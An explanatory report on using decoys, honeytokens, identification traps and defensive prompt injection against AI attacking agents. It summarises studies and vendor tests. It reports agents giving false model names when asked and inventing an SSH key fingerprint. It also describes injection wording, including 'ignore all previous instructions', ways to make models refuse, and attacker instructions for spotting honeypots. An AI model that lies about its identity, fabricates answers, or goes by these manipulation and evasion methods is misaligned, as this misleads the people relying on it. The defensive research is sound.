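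In one study, 52 students planted 1,300 decoys on their own computers to measure how often they touched the decoys by accident. In another, volunteers acted as thieves on someone else's computer, and well-placed decoys exposed all of them within ten minutes. The volunteers searched by hand, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to software.

### How far to trust the alert

In the previous section's base-rate example, one session in 100,000 was hostile, and only about one in 1,050 of the detector's alerts was true. Suppose the defender instead uses a decoy that 80% of intruders touch and that one harmless session in 100,000 touches by accident. The decoy raises an average of 0.8 true alerts and one false alert per 100,000 sessions, so about 44% of its alerts are true (0.8 divided by 1.8).

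Over ten million sessions, 100 of them hostile, the detector would catch 95 intruders and raise about 100,000 false alerts, while the decoy would catch 80 and raise about 100 false alerts. A defender relying on the decoy would miss 15 more intruders but could have a person investigate every alert immediately. Catching those 15 with the detector helps little if nobody investigates their alerts in time. A defender can also run both and treat the decoy's alerts as the urgent ones.

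The numbers are invented, and as with the detector, the rate of false alerts matters most. If the decoy caught only 40% of intruders, 29% of its alerts would still come from intruders. If instead one harmless session in 10,000 touched it, the share would drop to 7%. Several Grafana employees set off fake keys while exploring before the company told staff about them, but a quick question to each employee resolved the alerts. Telling staff reduces such accidents but may warn a dishonest employee. Grafana also advises against planting many keys in public code repositories, where automated scanners keep finding and testing them.

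### How likely is an intruder to meet a decoy?

The 80% was an assumption too. A decoy catches only intruders who come across it, and a simple model gives a baseline for how often that happens. Suppose a system holds 100 resources, such as files and servers, of which five are decoys. An agent opens 20 of the 100 at random and leaves 80 unopened. The chance that all five decoys are among those 80 is

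(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The agent therefore misses every decoy 32% of the time. If ten of the 100 resources were decoys, it would miss them all about 10% of the time. A more thorough agent is easier to catch. With five decoys, an agent that opened 40 resources would miss them all 7% of the time.

An agent that opens everything is certain to touch a decoy, but it may reach its real target first. Suppose there are *d* decoys and one real target, and the agent opens all the resources in random order. Each of these *d* + 1 items is equally likely to be the first of them opened, so the agent touches a decoy before the target with probability *d*/(*d* + 1). This is 83% with five decoys, and doubling the number to ten raises it only to 91%.

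Removing real targets can help more than adding decoys. If a system holds five working administrator keys, any of which would serve the agent's purpose, and five decoys, the chance that the agent tries a decoy first is 5/10. Deleting four of the real keys, which is prevention, raises that chance to 5/6.

The same model gives a rough lead time. With 100 resources and five decoys, an agent that opens a decoy first reaches the target about 43 openings later on average. At three seconds per opening, that takes a little over two minutes, which is about the shortest delay Thinkst quotes for an alert through Amazon's log. A person who spent a minute on each file would take about 43 minutes.

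Real agents list a folder and open the files whose names seem relevant to the goal, search thousands of files at once for words such as "password", and follow references from one file to the next. They also stop when they have what they need. A decoy on the way to the target is therefore much more likely to work than the random model implies, and a decoy in an irrelevant folder may never work.

The model can allow for this by giving each resource a weight, with the agent more likely to choose heavier ones next. The chance that the agent reaches a decoy before the target is then the decoys' total weight divided by the combined weight of the decoys and the target. One decoy that is five times as attractive as the target works as well as five decoys that are each as attractive as the target. But if a settings file points straight to the target and makes it 20 times as attractive as each of five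 decoys, the chance falls to 5/25, or 20%.

Several decoys can also fail at once if an intruder's tool recognises something they have in common. Grafana says that TruffleHog can recognise Thinkst's free keys without contacting AWS, and Grafana pays for a version that TruffleHog does not recognise. Tracebit explains that an AWS key contains the number of the account it belongs to, so a tool can check that number against a list of accounts known to issue decoys. Planting more of the free keys would not help against an intruder with such a tool. Bowen and colleagues want decoys to vary for this reason.

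### Is the intruder an AI?

Most tripwires reveal that somebody is inside, but not what kind of intruder it is. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify AI agents by exploiting language models' tendency to follow written instructions. They adapted a honeypot that imitates a server open to remote logins, and put prompt injections in its greeting, some of its files and the output of common commands. One injection mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president.

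An ordinary attack script can't answer a question like that, so a correct answer rules one out. In Reworr and Volkov's tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone proves little, since most scripts are just as fast, but an answer that is both correct and quick is unlikely to come from a script or a person.

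The honeypot ran on ten internet addresses for about three months. It recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from potential AI agents. The true number may be lower, because in one of the eight sessions the visitor followed the injected instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which Reworr and Volkov thought more typical of a person.

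These figures predate the large AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of how common such attackers are today. The 1.7-second threshold came from a single model, and many agents now pause for longer than that between commands. Agents have also become much better at recognising prompt injections.

### Which AI is it?

In *Say Shibboleth* (November 2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues try to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The title refers to a Bible story in which people's pronunciation of the word "shibboleth" gives away who they are. A shibboleth trap is a honeypot service that gives the intruder something it wants only after the intruder supplies information that varies between AI systems. The defender sees only the requests that reach the honeypot, not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

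One of the traps appears to hold passwords and keys for a group of electricity substations. It uses MCP, a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools. To open a session, the agent has to name its model in a field that looks like a normal part of the protocol. It then has to write an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment, and a note on how to undo the change. Once the server accepts all three, it releases the fake keys.

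Agents often give a wrong name even when nobody has told them to lie. Across the three traps that required a name, 32% of runs included at least one false name, often that of a retired model. An agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 69 different strings in 123 attempts. The researchers made a list of common false names and took the first name not on the list as the answer. That name was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name the agent gave.

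If an agent gives no usable name, the defender may still be able to identify the model from its writing. The classifier counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to unusual ones, and picks the known model with the most similar profile. To add a new model, the defender only needs a few samples of its writing from simulated attacks. Used alone, this method picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on the MCP trap and 54% on a second trap, an imitation help desk for approving system changes. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

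Together, the names and the writing identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs on these two traps. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers left one harness or one type of task out of the classifier's training data. The names alone were right in 88 to 90% of runs, so the combined figure mostly measures how readily an agent will name its model when a service it is trying to use requires it.

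A direct request worked much worse. Pasquini and colleagues put a published prompt injection on a version of the same server, asking the agent to report its model. None of 30 runs produced the agent's real name, whereas the required field produced it in 14 of 15 runs. Every agent that met the injection recognised it as one. Some still replied, with empty messages or made-up names, so an injection may reveal that the intruder is an AI. But many agents also told their operators that the machine was a honeypot.

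#### When the agent hides its identity

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to lie. When six models were instructed never to reveal their names and to give the name of a different, real model instead, they gave the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, as did the accuracy of the combined method, because it accepts any valid name. Accuracy based on the agents' writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

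That suggested a simple fix, which is to believe a name only if the defender already has writing samples from that model, and otherwise to identify the model from its writing. This raised accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names in the experiment belonged to models for which the researchers had no samples. If an attacker used the name of a model that the defender did have samples of, the defender would wrongly accept it unless they also checked that the writing matched the name.

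The 77% figure comes from only one task, and the classifier had already seen writing from each of these models on that task and in that harness. The researchers also didn't tell the agents to disguise their style, which a careful attacker might do by having a second model rewrite every message.

#### Identifying the harness

Harnesses have little effect on how a model writes, so the researchers looked for differences in how they run tools. Their fourth trap imitates a system for updating a fleet of machines and contains a log with three leaked credentials. Some harnesses hide parts of credentials before the model sees them, each by its own rules. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens certain tokens to the first six and last four characters. An agent that tries to log in with a token shortened this way is probably running in Hermes Agent.

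Two of the four harnesses in the test, OpenCode and Claude Code, hide nothing, so the trap also measures timing. It leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records whether the harness cancels it, keeps waiting, or lets the model carry on with something else. It also checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another. Rules that the researchers fixed before the test identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Most of the misses were short sessions that provided little evidence. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate that model's behaviour from the harness's.

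An attacker can easily change the name an agent gives, but is less likely to think of changing how long its harness waits for a command. But someone who writes their own harness can choose all of these settings, and a defender would then have nothing to compare them with.

None of this identifies the person behind an attack, but knowing the model helps because the company that runs it may be able to find and close the account. With a shibboleth trap, Hugging Face might have learned during the attack whether its intruder was using a commercial model or a downloadable one. Such a trap can also link attacks that use the same unusual combination of model and harness. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek V4.1 running in a harness that the researchers had not tested. They found few such cases, so the accuracy figures come from simulated attacks.

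### Tracing where copied text goes

Planted text can also identify an AI system after the text has left the defender's control. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated which scrapers (programs that copy web pages) supply which chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks that the server filled in differently for each visitor, so one scraper might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites and looked for the planted details in the answers.

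The researchers traced the sources of 18 chatbots. Six returned details that the sites had given only to visitors posing as ordinary web browsers. Qwen and Perplexity were among those that returned details given only to Google's search crawler, a connection neither company had documented. Twelve of the 18 kept repeating the content both after the researchers took some sites offline and after they told all scrapers to stay away from the others, probably because the chatbots or search engines had kept copies.

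A chatbot might produce one of the planted details by coincidence, so the researchers required at least two that pointed to the same scraper. They drew each detail from a list of at least 1,000 possibilities, which puts the chance of two accidental matches at about one in a million. They also ignored numbers, since a chatbot might mention one, such as the year 2024, for an unrelated reason.

A company could trace a leaked document by changing a few words in each copy. Like the separate keys in Grafana's repositories, each change identifies the source of a leak because it appears in only one place. But copying the text doesn't trigger an alert, and the defender has to look for it afterwards, so this kind of token gives no lead time.

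## Do AI agents touch decoys, and how early?

A tripwire gives useful warning only if intruders touch it before they do serious damage. Researchers tested decoys on professional human attackers before anyone tried them on AI agents, and the human results provide a baseline.

### Decoys against people

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional red-teamers (people paid to test an organisation's security by attacking its systems) spent two days trying to break into identical copies of a simulated network. The experimenters varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants to expect deception, and they tested all four combinations.

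The decoys raised significantly more alerts among red-teamers who had no warning, according to a passage from Ferguson-Walter's doctoral thesis quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025). However, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) found that decoys and a warning together had the greatest effect on the attack. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) also reports that red-teamers who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. So a warning seems to reduce the number of alerts but hinder the attack more.

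*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer et al., 2024) tested decoys with an online questionnaire instead of a network. Each question shows a snapshot of a system, such as a list of files or part of a web server's log. Some snapshots are harmless, some contain one of 19 real security risks, and some contain one of 25 kinds of decoy. After eight practice questions, participants mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps. This lets researchers compare many decoys without building them. When decoys were present, the 47 participants were about 22% less likely to target a real risk, which suggests the decoys drew their attention away from real weaknesses.

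### The same questionnaire given to AI models

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave Honeyquest to 21 language models from ten providers. The company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers*, reports 10,962 decisions on 174 questions, which works out at three per model for each question. The models fell for decoys about twice as often as the people in the original study:

| Where the decoy was | AI models | People |
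|---|---|---|
| List of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings file (.htaccess) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server's response | 84% | 36% |
| Request to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

Every model took bait more often than people did on average. The lowest rate was 61%, for Kimi K2 Thinking, and four models reached 92%. The models took the most obvious bait, such as a file of passwords, 83% to 100% of the time. Horizon3.ai therefore advises defenders to make bait conspicuous and plant it widely. But people recognised the same bait as a decoy 46% to 66% of the time, so a defender who followed this advice everywhere might catch fewer human intruders.

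The models often attacked decoys after writing that they suspected a trap. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it then attacked one 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% of cases and fell for 68%. Across the 21 models, how often a model recognised traps had almost no correlation with how often it attacked them.

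The 73.4% may exaggerate how often models knowingly attack a trap. In one of Horizon3.ai's examples, Kimi K2.5 identified decoys on lines 11 and 12 of a snapshot, then attacked a decoy on line 10 that it had missed. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a clearer example of knowingly taking the risk when it answered another question by noting that an absurdly old version of a web server could be a honeypot, "but worth probing". That answer is reasonable in a questionnaire, where marking a line has no consequences, but a real intruder that touches a decoy may lose its access.

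The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% against 44% for people. They may be better at spotting anything attackable, or they may just mark more lines, since a model that marked every line would find every real weakness and fall for every decoy. The rate at which models mark harmless lines would help distinguish between these explanations. The difference hardly matters for a tripwire, because an agent that touches everything still sets off the alarm.

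The decoys had no statistically detectable effect on how often the models marked real risks, so this result is not clear evidence that decoys draw an attacker away from real targets. A person who has found one promising line may move on, whereas a model can list the decoy and the real weakness in the same answer. Live tests can better show whether decoys divert an agent that has to spend time on each target.

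hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt in one turn, without tools or memory, and that the questions covered only reconnaissance. A questionnaire can show which bait looks attractive and how models compare with people who saw the same bait. But it puts the decoy in front of the model, so it can't show whether an agent at work would come across the decoy, or whether it would reach its real target first.

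The overall rates are therefore best read as the chance that an intruder attacks a decoy after seeing it. If an intruder sees three decoys and decides about each independently, a model with a 78.5% chance of attacking each one would attack at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.215³). A person with a 37% chance would do so 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). Real decisions aren't independent, because an intruder who distrusts one false password will probably distrust a similar one. Still, the calculation suggests that planting several different decoys can make up for much of the gap between people and models.

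In Horizon3.ai's figures, newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI fell for a smaller share of the decoys. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92%, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%, while GPT-5.4 fell for 82% and GPT-5.5 for 72%. These declines should worry defenders and give some reason to doubt Horizon3.ai's conclusion that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, though two short series don't establish a trend.

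### Agents in a live cloud account

Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which agents could act on what they found. The company gave ten models access to a real AWS account it had built for the test and ran 951 attacks. The agents took 14 minutes on average to obtain administrator rights.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper from the following month, describes the account the company uses for this research. It contains about 300 resources, named and configured like those of a real business. Tracebit deliberately left ten routes for an attacker to exploit, including stored passwords and a permissions policy that its holder can rewrite to become an administrator. Each agent starts with the access key of a user with few rights. Its instructions are to act as a red-teamer, explore the whole environment, do as much as possible without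 destroying anything, and be stealthy where it can.

In 95.9% of the June runs that reached administrator rights, the agent touched a decoy before its first critical action. Half of the agents touched their first decoy in under two minutes, and the median lead time was eight minutes. Brucato (2026) notes in *Webinar* that the 95.9% covers only the runs that ended in a compromise, not all 951. Defenders most need to detect the compromises, but in 4.1% of them the agent reached its first critical action without touching a decoy first.

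The median lead time was eight minutes, so half were shorter. Thinkst warns its customers that Amazon's logging may delay alerts. If Tracebit measured lead time from when the agent touched the decoy rather than from when the alert arrived, a ten-minute delay would use up all of it in more than half of the runs.

Agents have also become faster since June. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), published in October, 41 of 71 runs without added traps reached an objective within five minutes. The objectives included reading protected data and running code as well as gaining more rights, so this isn't directly comparable with the 14-minute average. But if an agent touches a decoy after two minutes and steals data after five, defenders have only about three minutes to respond.

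The instructions probably made the agents more likely to touch decoys, since an agent told to explore everything opens more resources than one told to fetch a particular database. Some real attackers do give their agents broad goals, but the 95.9% figure is probably too high for an attacker who already knows where the valuable data is.

### When agents expect decoys

When Tracebit also warned some agents that deception might be present, full compromise fell from 20% of runs to 3%. Its later working paper defines full compromise as gaining administrator rights plus a lasting way back in. Tracebit scored 599 runs across the ten models and four conditions. If each condition had an equal share, about 150 runs, the drop would be from roughly 30 full compromises to four or five, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

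The result resembles Tularosa's, where decoys combined with a warning affected people most. One possible explanation is that an agent expecting traps also passes over real weaknesses, because an administrator key exposed by mistake looks much the same as one planted by a security team.

hrbrmstr sees a conflict with the questionnaire. Honeyquest asks every model to mark suspected traps, so all 21 models had in effect been warned, and they attacked most of the decoys anyway. The two results may be compatible, because one counts decoys attacked and the other counts successful compromises. A warned agent might go on touching decoys while it becomes too cautious to follow the real route to the end. Comparing how often warned and unwarned agents touch decoys in the same account would show whether this is what happens.

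The attacker writes the agent's instructions, so a defender can't put a warning there. A defender could say in a login message or an internal document that the system contains decoys, but the 3% figure comes from agents that Tracebit warned in their instructions, and an agent may give less weight to a notice it finds along the way. An attacker can also go beyond a general warning and tell an agent how to detect honeypots. In *Rouxii* (2026), such instructions raised the share of honeypots that agents correctly identified from 19% to 97%.

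### Teams of agents running in ARTEX

ARTEX is an attack tool that gives a team of AI agents a goal and lets them work out how to reach it. Its developer withdrew the original in October 2026, but other people had already made their own versions. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published that November, reports that agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs of one version, AntiFox, in the company's AWS environment.

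| Model running in ARTEX | Runs | Median time to first decoy touch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s |

Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, but they could still miss occasionally. If agents missed every decoy in 5% of runs, a series of 59 would contain no misses about one time in 20. The tests also don't show how much warning decoys would normally give before an agent reaches an objective, because Tracebit had added nine traps meant to slow or mislead the agents. Only 11 of the 59 runs reached an objective, and those may have taken longer than they would have without the traps.

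Astra was the exception among the six models. In Tracebit's October tests, which compared models rather than attack tools, its runs lasted nine minutes and completed 2.4 objectives on average when there were no added traps. A decoy that an agent touches after 12 minutes is no help against an attack that finishes in nine, although ARTEX may well work more slowly because it has to coordinate several agents, and the traps themselves may have delayed the first touch.

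Real ARTEX attacks appear to take longer than the ones in Tracebit's test account. Tracebit cites Google's incident responders, who saw one attacker go from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in another case in 15 minutes. According to an FBI advisory, some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. A real company's network is usually larger and messier than a test account with 300 resources and ten prepared ways in. An agent may need more time to find both the decoys and the real weaknesses, so the lead time could be longer or shorter than in the test.

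These agents also seem likely to meet decoys because, according to Google, they give up stealth for speed. In Google's reports, one agent listed more than 110,000 objects in a company's directory of users and machines. Another produced 240 log entries while trying to get from a database to control of the server. The lack of stealth helps passive detection too, although someone has to pick out those 240 entries from everything else in the log.

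### How far to trust these results

Horizon3.ai sells security products and Tracebit sells decoys. In the post that introduced its June research, Tracebit described offensive AI agents as "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", because an agent can check large amounts of data for signs that a resource is fake, such as a password nobody has used for six months. Tracebit therefore had a strong commercial interest in whether agents touch decoys. It has also published less convenient findings, including that more capable models are harder to deceive.

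Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result, but a bigger problem is that it built the account, left the weaknesses in it and decided where the decoys went. As the weighted model in the previous section showed, those choices can change the result a great deal. A defender with less experience, or with a system that has grown untidily for ten years, may place decoys less well. Tracebit also excluded runs in which the model refused to attack or failed for technical reasons, at least in its October tests. That is sensible for measuring what a working attacker does, but the figures therefore don't cover every attempted attack.

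Thinkst, which also sells decoys, reports an even better result in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026). Its decoy is a web server that greets any agent that finds it, offers to help with the agent's goal and asks questions, such as which systems the agent plans to attack next. Thinkst writes that agents on its internal test networks set off these decoys "100% of the time", across both open and leading commercial models, but it doesn't give the number of runs. The agents' answers were less reliable than the alerts. When the decoy asked one agent for the fingerprint of an SSH key (a key for remote logins), the agent made one up.

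#### An independent test

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), by an independent researcher, provides the most useful outside check. Ghifiardi built a small web service that held invented records. Anyone with the right key could export them, and a debugging page leaked that key. He first put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a false key, and tested an agent on two versions of this setup. Both times, the agent read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, in about a minute, without touching any decoys.

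He then closed the leak and put a false key in its place. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the real leak. It failed in all 20 sessions with the debugging page removed and in all 20 where the page supplied the false key. The system detected and cut off the agent in 19 of the false-key sessions. In the other one, the agent read the page but tried a different, invalid key.

Removing the leak therefore provided all of the protection. The decoy added an alert and a way to cut off that client, which a missing page can't provide. It worked so well because the agent was already heading for that page. Ghifiardi's instructions for these 60 sessions told the agent where the page was, so the 19 out of 20 result measures how often an agent uses a false key it has found and is little evidence of how often it would find one.

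The models were also small enough to run on a single computer. The first had 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the second had 4 billion. A stronger agent might explore more widely and touch the optional decoys, or it might go to the real key even faster. The first experiment tested each arrangement only once, which is enough to show that a decoy beside the route can fail completely, but not how often it does.

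Ghifiardi also measured how quickly a decoy can trigger a response. In a test on Google's cloud, an attacking client with a valid key logged in to a honeypot. An automatic rule blocked the client from the records within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The honeypot sent its alert straight to the defence instead of waiting for a cloud provider's log. A defender who needs to act within a few minutes would benefit from the same kind of direct alert.

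#### False alarms

None of these tests measured how often decoys raise false alarms in a working company. Tracebit's account had no employees, and Ghifiardi lists the lack of realistic harmless traffic among the limits of his work. A detection rate of 95.9% does not measure how many false alerts a security team would have to read.

Ghifiardi saw one legitimate agent use a decoy key. He had given it the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, chose the key it found there instead and lost its access. Coding agents create the same risk in ordinary companies. In the product announcement that reports its June figures, Tracebit says these agents read everything they can reach, "including canaries". It now labels alerts from agents the customer has approved and configures those agents to avoid its decoys.

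Even if agents rarely touch decoys by accident, false alerts could far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's coding agents run 5,000 sessions a day and one session in 1,000 touches a decoy by accident. The company would get five false alerts a day, or about 1,800 a year. If two hostile agents got in during the year and each touched a decoy, only about one alert in 900 would be real, which is nearly as bad as the anomaly detector in the earlier example. Alerting only when someone uses a false key, rather than whenever an agent reads the file containing it, should reduce false alerts considerably, but no test has yet shown by how much.

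#### Detections outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have published a case in which a decoy inside a working company caught an AI agent during a real attack. The closest case is from 2025, when false keys exposed an intruder at Grafana, but Grafana did not report that the intruder was an AI agent. Honeypots open to the whole internet, such as Reworr and Volkov's, have recorded contacts from likely AI agents, but they can't show how early such agents would touch a decoy placed among a company's real targets.

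Tracebit went through the Hugging Face intrusion step by step and listed the decoys that could have raised an alert. For example, a false key that only a machine's administrator can read would have shown that an agent had taken over the machine, and false credentials for Hugging Face's clusters might have caught it moving further. SANS, a security training organisation, also recommends decoys, based on a study of the same incident. It argues that agents can't easily tell valid credentials from false ones.

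These are reconstructions, but they rely on behaviour that did occur. The agents collected credentials wherever they found them and used them to reach other systems, so they would probably have tried a decoy stored among the real ones. The decoy's alert would then have had to reach a responder over a weekend, which the alert from Hugging Face's own monitoring failed to do.

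## Can planted text stop an attacking agent?

A tripwire's alert helps only if somebody acts on it within minutes, so several researchers have tried to make the decoy itself stop the attack. They plant text in it that changes what the agent's model does next. In a July 2026 test, one such text cut the share of attacks that gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%. The effect depends heavily on the attacker's model and the kind of text.

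### How the text takes effect

Suppose an attacking agent asks a cloud service for a stored password, and the defender has planted text in the reply. The reply is added to the model's context, so the planted text affects the agent's next action. The defender doesn't need access to the model or the attacker's machine. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that this works because agents rely heavily on the text they observe.

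Planted text can change the model's choice in three ways:

- **Instructions.** The text tells the model to do something, such as end its task. This is defensive prompt injection, and it fails if the model recognises that the instruction didn't come from its operator.
- **Refusal triggers.** The text raises a subject that the model's developer or host has restricted, so the model refuses to continue or the host cuts it off. The model doesn't have to obey anything, but somebody must have set a restriction.
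- **Misleading facts.** A false log entry might record that an engineer fixed every known flaw on a server last week. An agent that believes it has a sensible reason to move on.

### The first experiments

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, introduced the name "defensive prompt injection". Heckel was most concerned about models that anyone can download, because users can strip out their safety training and no provider sees how they are used. He had agents attack retired practice machines from HackTheBox, a training site for hackers. He then put honeypots among the targets, with injections in the greeting that a server sends to anyone who connects, and found that the injections could defeat the attacks.

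Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, automated the idea in a program called Mantis, which runs decoy services beside a machine's real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a login page that has a well-known type of flaw and displays a database error as a hint. Mantis adds an injection to its reply only after a visitor has exploited the decoy. The delay helps confirm that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers also found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress.

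The wording of the injection also mattered. Congratulating the agent on having almost compromised the target and giving it one last command to run worked better than the classic "ignore all previous instructions". Human visitors don't normally see the injection, because Mantis surrounds it with formatting codes that make a terminal hide it, or puts it in a comment that a web browser doesn't display. But an agent's harness passes on the raw reply, including the hidden text.

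The injected command either sent the agent into an endless fake file system or made it open its own machine to the defender. The second is a counterattack, which raises legal questions. A defence counted as successful only if the agent failed to reach its goal and the sabotage worked. Mantis was over 95% effective against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones detect injections much more often.

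### Defending mostly without injections

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) develops a wider set of defences, most of which don't need prompt injection. It describes the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it.

The defender moves first, changing or adding to the text an intruder could read on the network, including file names, log entries, web pages and server greetings. These changes must not break anything or confuse legitimate users. The agent can then take any number of steps. Each tool it runs returns some of the altered text, and the agent must plan from this without being told which parts are false. It wins by gaining full control of one machine, while the defender aims to stop, delay or detect it. No human may help the agent during a run, on the grounds that an attacker who has to step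 in loses the speed that made an agent worth using.

Moving first lets the defender prepare the ground, but it also means writing the text before knowing which model will read it. The researchers therefore looked for weaknesses common to many models, and listed seven:

| Weakness | How a defender can use it |
|---|---|
| Bias towards famous examples in the training data | Advertise a notorious old flaw |
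| Reliance on text the agent can't verify | Plant false statements |
| Limited memory | Bury the real lead under false ones |
| Following one lead to its end before trying another | Lay a long false trail |
| Hallucination (inventing things that aren't there) | Promise a password that doesn't exist |
| Trouble with special characters and rare strings | Plant characters that a person and a model read differently |
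| Safety rules | Raise a subject the model must refuse |

From these they derived six tactics, which contain 15 techniques:

| Tactic | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Mislead perception | Plant false beliefs; distort data with special characters |
| Divert attention | Give false version numbers; lead the agent to other machines |
| Specialised lures | Leave bait so obvious that a skilled person would avoid it; plant honeytokens that a person and a model copy differently |
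| Corrupt the model's work | Flood it with false leads; slow it with huge files; send it in circles; plant strings that garble its output |
| Manipulate its role | Trigger safety refusals; inject new instructions |
| Force it to run code | On the attacker's machine; on the defender's machine, to raise an alarm; to waste computing time |

A defender needs a prompt injection only to give the agent new instructions. Eleven of the techniques use misinformation, which can be very simple. When the model read in a log entry that all known flaws had been dealt with, it stopped considering the flaws it had in mind, even if the entry appeared somewhere odd, such as in a web page. A note that nobody was allowed to run security tests on the machine also made a model call off its attack.

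#### How often it worked

The researchers wrote 249 pieces of text and put each in 17 kinds of place, for a total of 4,233 planted items. They showed the items to three attack tools running on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The text had its intended effect 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. However, a false fact counted as a success as soon as the agent added it to its notes. An agent can note a false lead and still find the real one, so these percentages don't measure how often the text would stop an attack.

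In a test on 11 practice machines, PentestGPT, an attack tool running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without any defence and three times with ten planted items. Without the defence, it broke into seven of the machines at least once, succeeding in 14 of 33 attempts. With the planted items, it never got in. The paper reports this as a 100% success rate for the defence, but the agent couldn't break into the other four machines even when they were undefended.

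#### Attackers who know about the defence

The researchers then gave the attacker various countermeasures, again using GPT-4o. They measured how often the planted text still worked and how much harmless text the agent wrongly rejected:

| Attacker's countermeasure | Planted text still worked | Harmless text rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | not measured |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper, added to each input | 78% | 9% |
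| Similar examples of planted text, added to each input | 74% | 8% |
| Simple text classifier | 70% | 6% |
| Majority vote of all the detectors | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-4o retrained on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Larger text classifier | 5% | 66% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 1% | 94% |
| Warning text optimised by computer | 0.4% | 99% |

The warnings protected the agent almost completely, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including the information it needed for the attack. The majority vote gave the attacker the best balance. Even with the vote, the researchers calculate, an agent that met ten planted items would fall for at least one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.86¹⁰). This assumes the ten results are independent, but an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise similar ones.

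Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that an attacker must either fall for planted text or distrust so much real text that it can't act. That was largely true for GPT-4o, because it could hardly tell the two apart. But a model that is better at this can avoid more traps without rejecting as much real text. Even in 2025 the trade-off varied between models. Given the same excerpts from the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell for 49% of the planted text and rejected only 8% of the harmless text.

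#### Which weaknesses may have faded

The researchers expected all seven weaknesses to last, because they come from the way language models are built and trained. Limited memory seems to have faded the most. In one of their tests, an agent with a short task list always chose the one obviously valuable task. With a list of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), made up mostly of irrelevant tasks, its accuracy fell to around 20%. By July 2026, agents in Tracebit's cloud account had usually read tens of thousands of tokens before reaching a decoy, and the best of them still took over the account in most runs that had no trap. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody had written that material to distract the agents.

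When a team of agents can explore several leads at once, as ARTEX's agents do, it matters less if one agent follows a single lead to its end. The strings that garbled a model's output mainly affected particular downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1, and the researchers reported them to the developers in April 2025. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also note in *AgentSnare* that advanced agents can learn to recognise and bypass decoys set up in advance.

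The bias towards famous examples has probably lasted better as a weakness, since AI models nearly always took the most obvious bait in the Honeyquest questionnaire. Defenders could also still exploit the models' safety rules in 2026.

### Text that makes a model refuse

Malware authors used refusal triggers before defenders did. Tracebit cites reports of malware containing text meant to make AI tools refuse to inspect it. In July 2026 the company published a test of the same trick as a defence, which it calls a context bomb.

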